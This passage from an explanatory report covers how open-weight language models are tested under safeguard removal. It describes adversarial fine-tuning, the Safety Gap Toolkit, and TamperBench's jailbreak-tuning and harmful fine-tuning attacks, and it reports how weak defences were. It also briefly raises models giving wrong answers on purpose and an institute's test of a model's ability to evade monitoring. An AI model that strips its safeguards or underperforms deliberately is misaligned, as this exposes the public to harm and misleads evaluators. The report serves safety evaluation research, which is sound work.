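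The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance over the best of them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is a stronger test of capability than testing a helpful-only version, which shows what a model can do once it stops refusing but not how much a determined user could improve it. The study supports the claim that a well-resourced team could not push the model past a certain level. It does not show that the knowledge is absent, and a better training method might go further. That possibility matters more for open weights than for a hosted service, because a developer can't withdraw released weights when better methods appear. The comparison with other open models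 also has a drawback, because small increases over what is already public add up if every developer accepts them.

Not every open-weight developer has published tests of this kind. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what companies had disclosed by July 2025. It counted more than ten biology and chemistry evaluations for Claude 4 Opus, a closed model, and none for DeepSeek R1, whose weights anyone can download and modify. This is not evidence that R1 is dangerous or safe, but it left the public without the developer's own estimate of the risk.

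### Why the gap grows with model size

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, provides software for measuring how much dangerous capability an open model's safeguards hold back. The researchers used several methods to remove the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They compared the versions with and without safeguards on refusal rates, writing quality, and knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The gap between the two versions grew with model size.

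For example, suppose a small model can correctly answer 30% of a set of dangerous questions and a large one can answer 80%, but both refuse 95% of the questions, regardless of whether they can answer them. With safeguards, they answer 1.5% and 4% correctly, so they look almost equally safe. Without safeguards, the figures are 30% and 80%, so testing only with safeguards would understate the large model's capability by much more.

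Tests that find no harmful behavior can become less informative as models improve. A developer that relies on a steady refusal rate across model generations could miss a large increase in the harmful capability users can get by fine-tuning.

### Twenty-one models under searched attacks

The danger of a stripped model depends partly on how well the attacker chooses the training settings, so *TamperBench* searches for good settings instead of using one fixed attack. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. It used nine kinds of tampering: six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data, and one that altered the model's internal representations as it ran.

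For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers, as scored from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. They excluded any setting that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, by more than a tenth.

Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective method overall was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak. It averaged 0.84 and was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. The other five kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.76 to 0.82.

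Harmless fine-tuning also weakened the safeguards. For the standard Llama 3 8B, the two harmless methods gave an average score of 0.35. Because the researchers kept the most harmful of 40 settings, this score is closer to the worst result a well-meaning developer might get by accident than to the usual one.

Without the limit on lost ability, the search for the most harmful answers cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18% under one attack. The damaged model still complied with harmful requests, but it would probably have been little use to anyone making them.

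Most defences made little difference. TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning, lowered the worst score for Llama 3 8B by 0.12. But even before the attacks, the TAR-trained model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that drop came from not following the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

A defence can look effective if the evaluator chooses a weak attack. Researchers tuned a defence called Booster against an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, Booster lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every Booster setting they tried. A developer who published only the first result would make an open model look much safer than it is.

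The main tests covered small models, but a few experiments suggest that larger ones are no harder to tamper with. Harmful fine-tuning raised Llama 3 70B's score to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B's to 0.86, compared with 0.81.

*TamperBench* is strong evidence against the claim that safeguards protect an open model. It is weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities, because StrongREJECT does not measure whether instructions that look convincing would work. The study also leaves out models that never learned the harmful material, such as those trained on filtered data.

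### What outside evaluators can learn

An outside evaluator who can only send prompts through an application programming interface (API) can sample many answers and look for jailbreaks, which is enough to test the safeguards that users face. But if the model refuses, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have answered correctly, and even a wrong answer could be deliberate.

Evaluators who use an API also may not get all the information they need. When the UK AI Security Institute studied whether Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. The institute also lacked the time to complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it made no overall claim about how easy the model is to monitor.

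Evaluators with more access avoid some of these obstacles. The private organisations that looked for jailbreaks in Astra could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request, so they could search for weak points more systematically than ordinary users. SecureBio used a helpful-only version, so it could measure capability without most refusals. Neither kind of access is enough to show that knowledge is absent, because further training might still bring it back.

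Evaluators need access to the weights, or a developer willing to run the tests for them, for nearly all tests that can distinguish suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge. The same applies when they use tampering to estimate what undiscovered prompts might achieve.

Independent testing matters because developers of defences tend to report better results than outsiders find. According to a review cited in *TamperBench*, papers on tamper-resistant models often report that the models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other teams attacked such models, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps.
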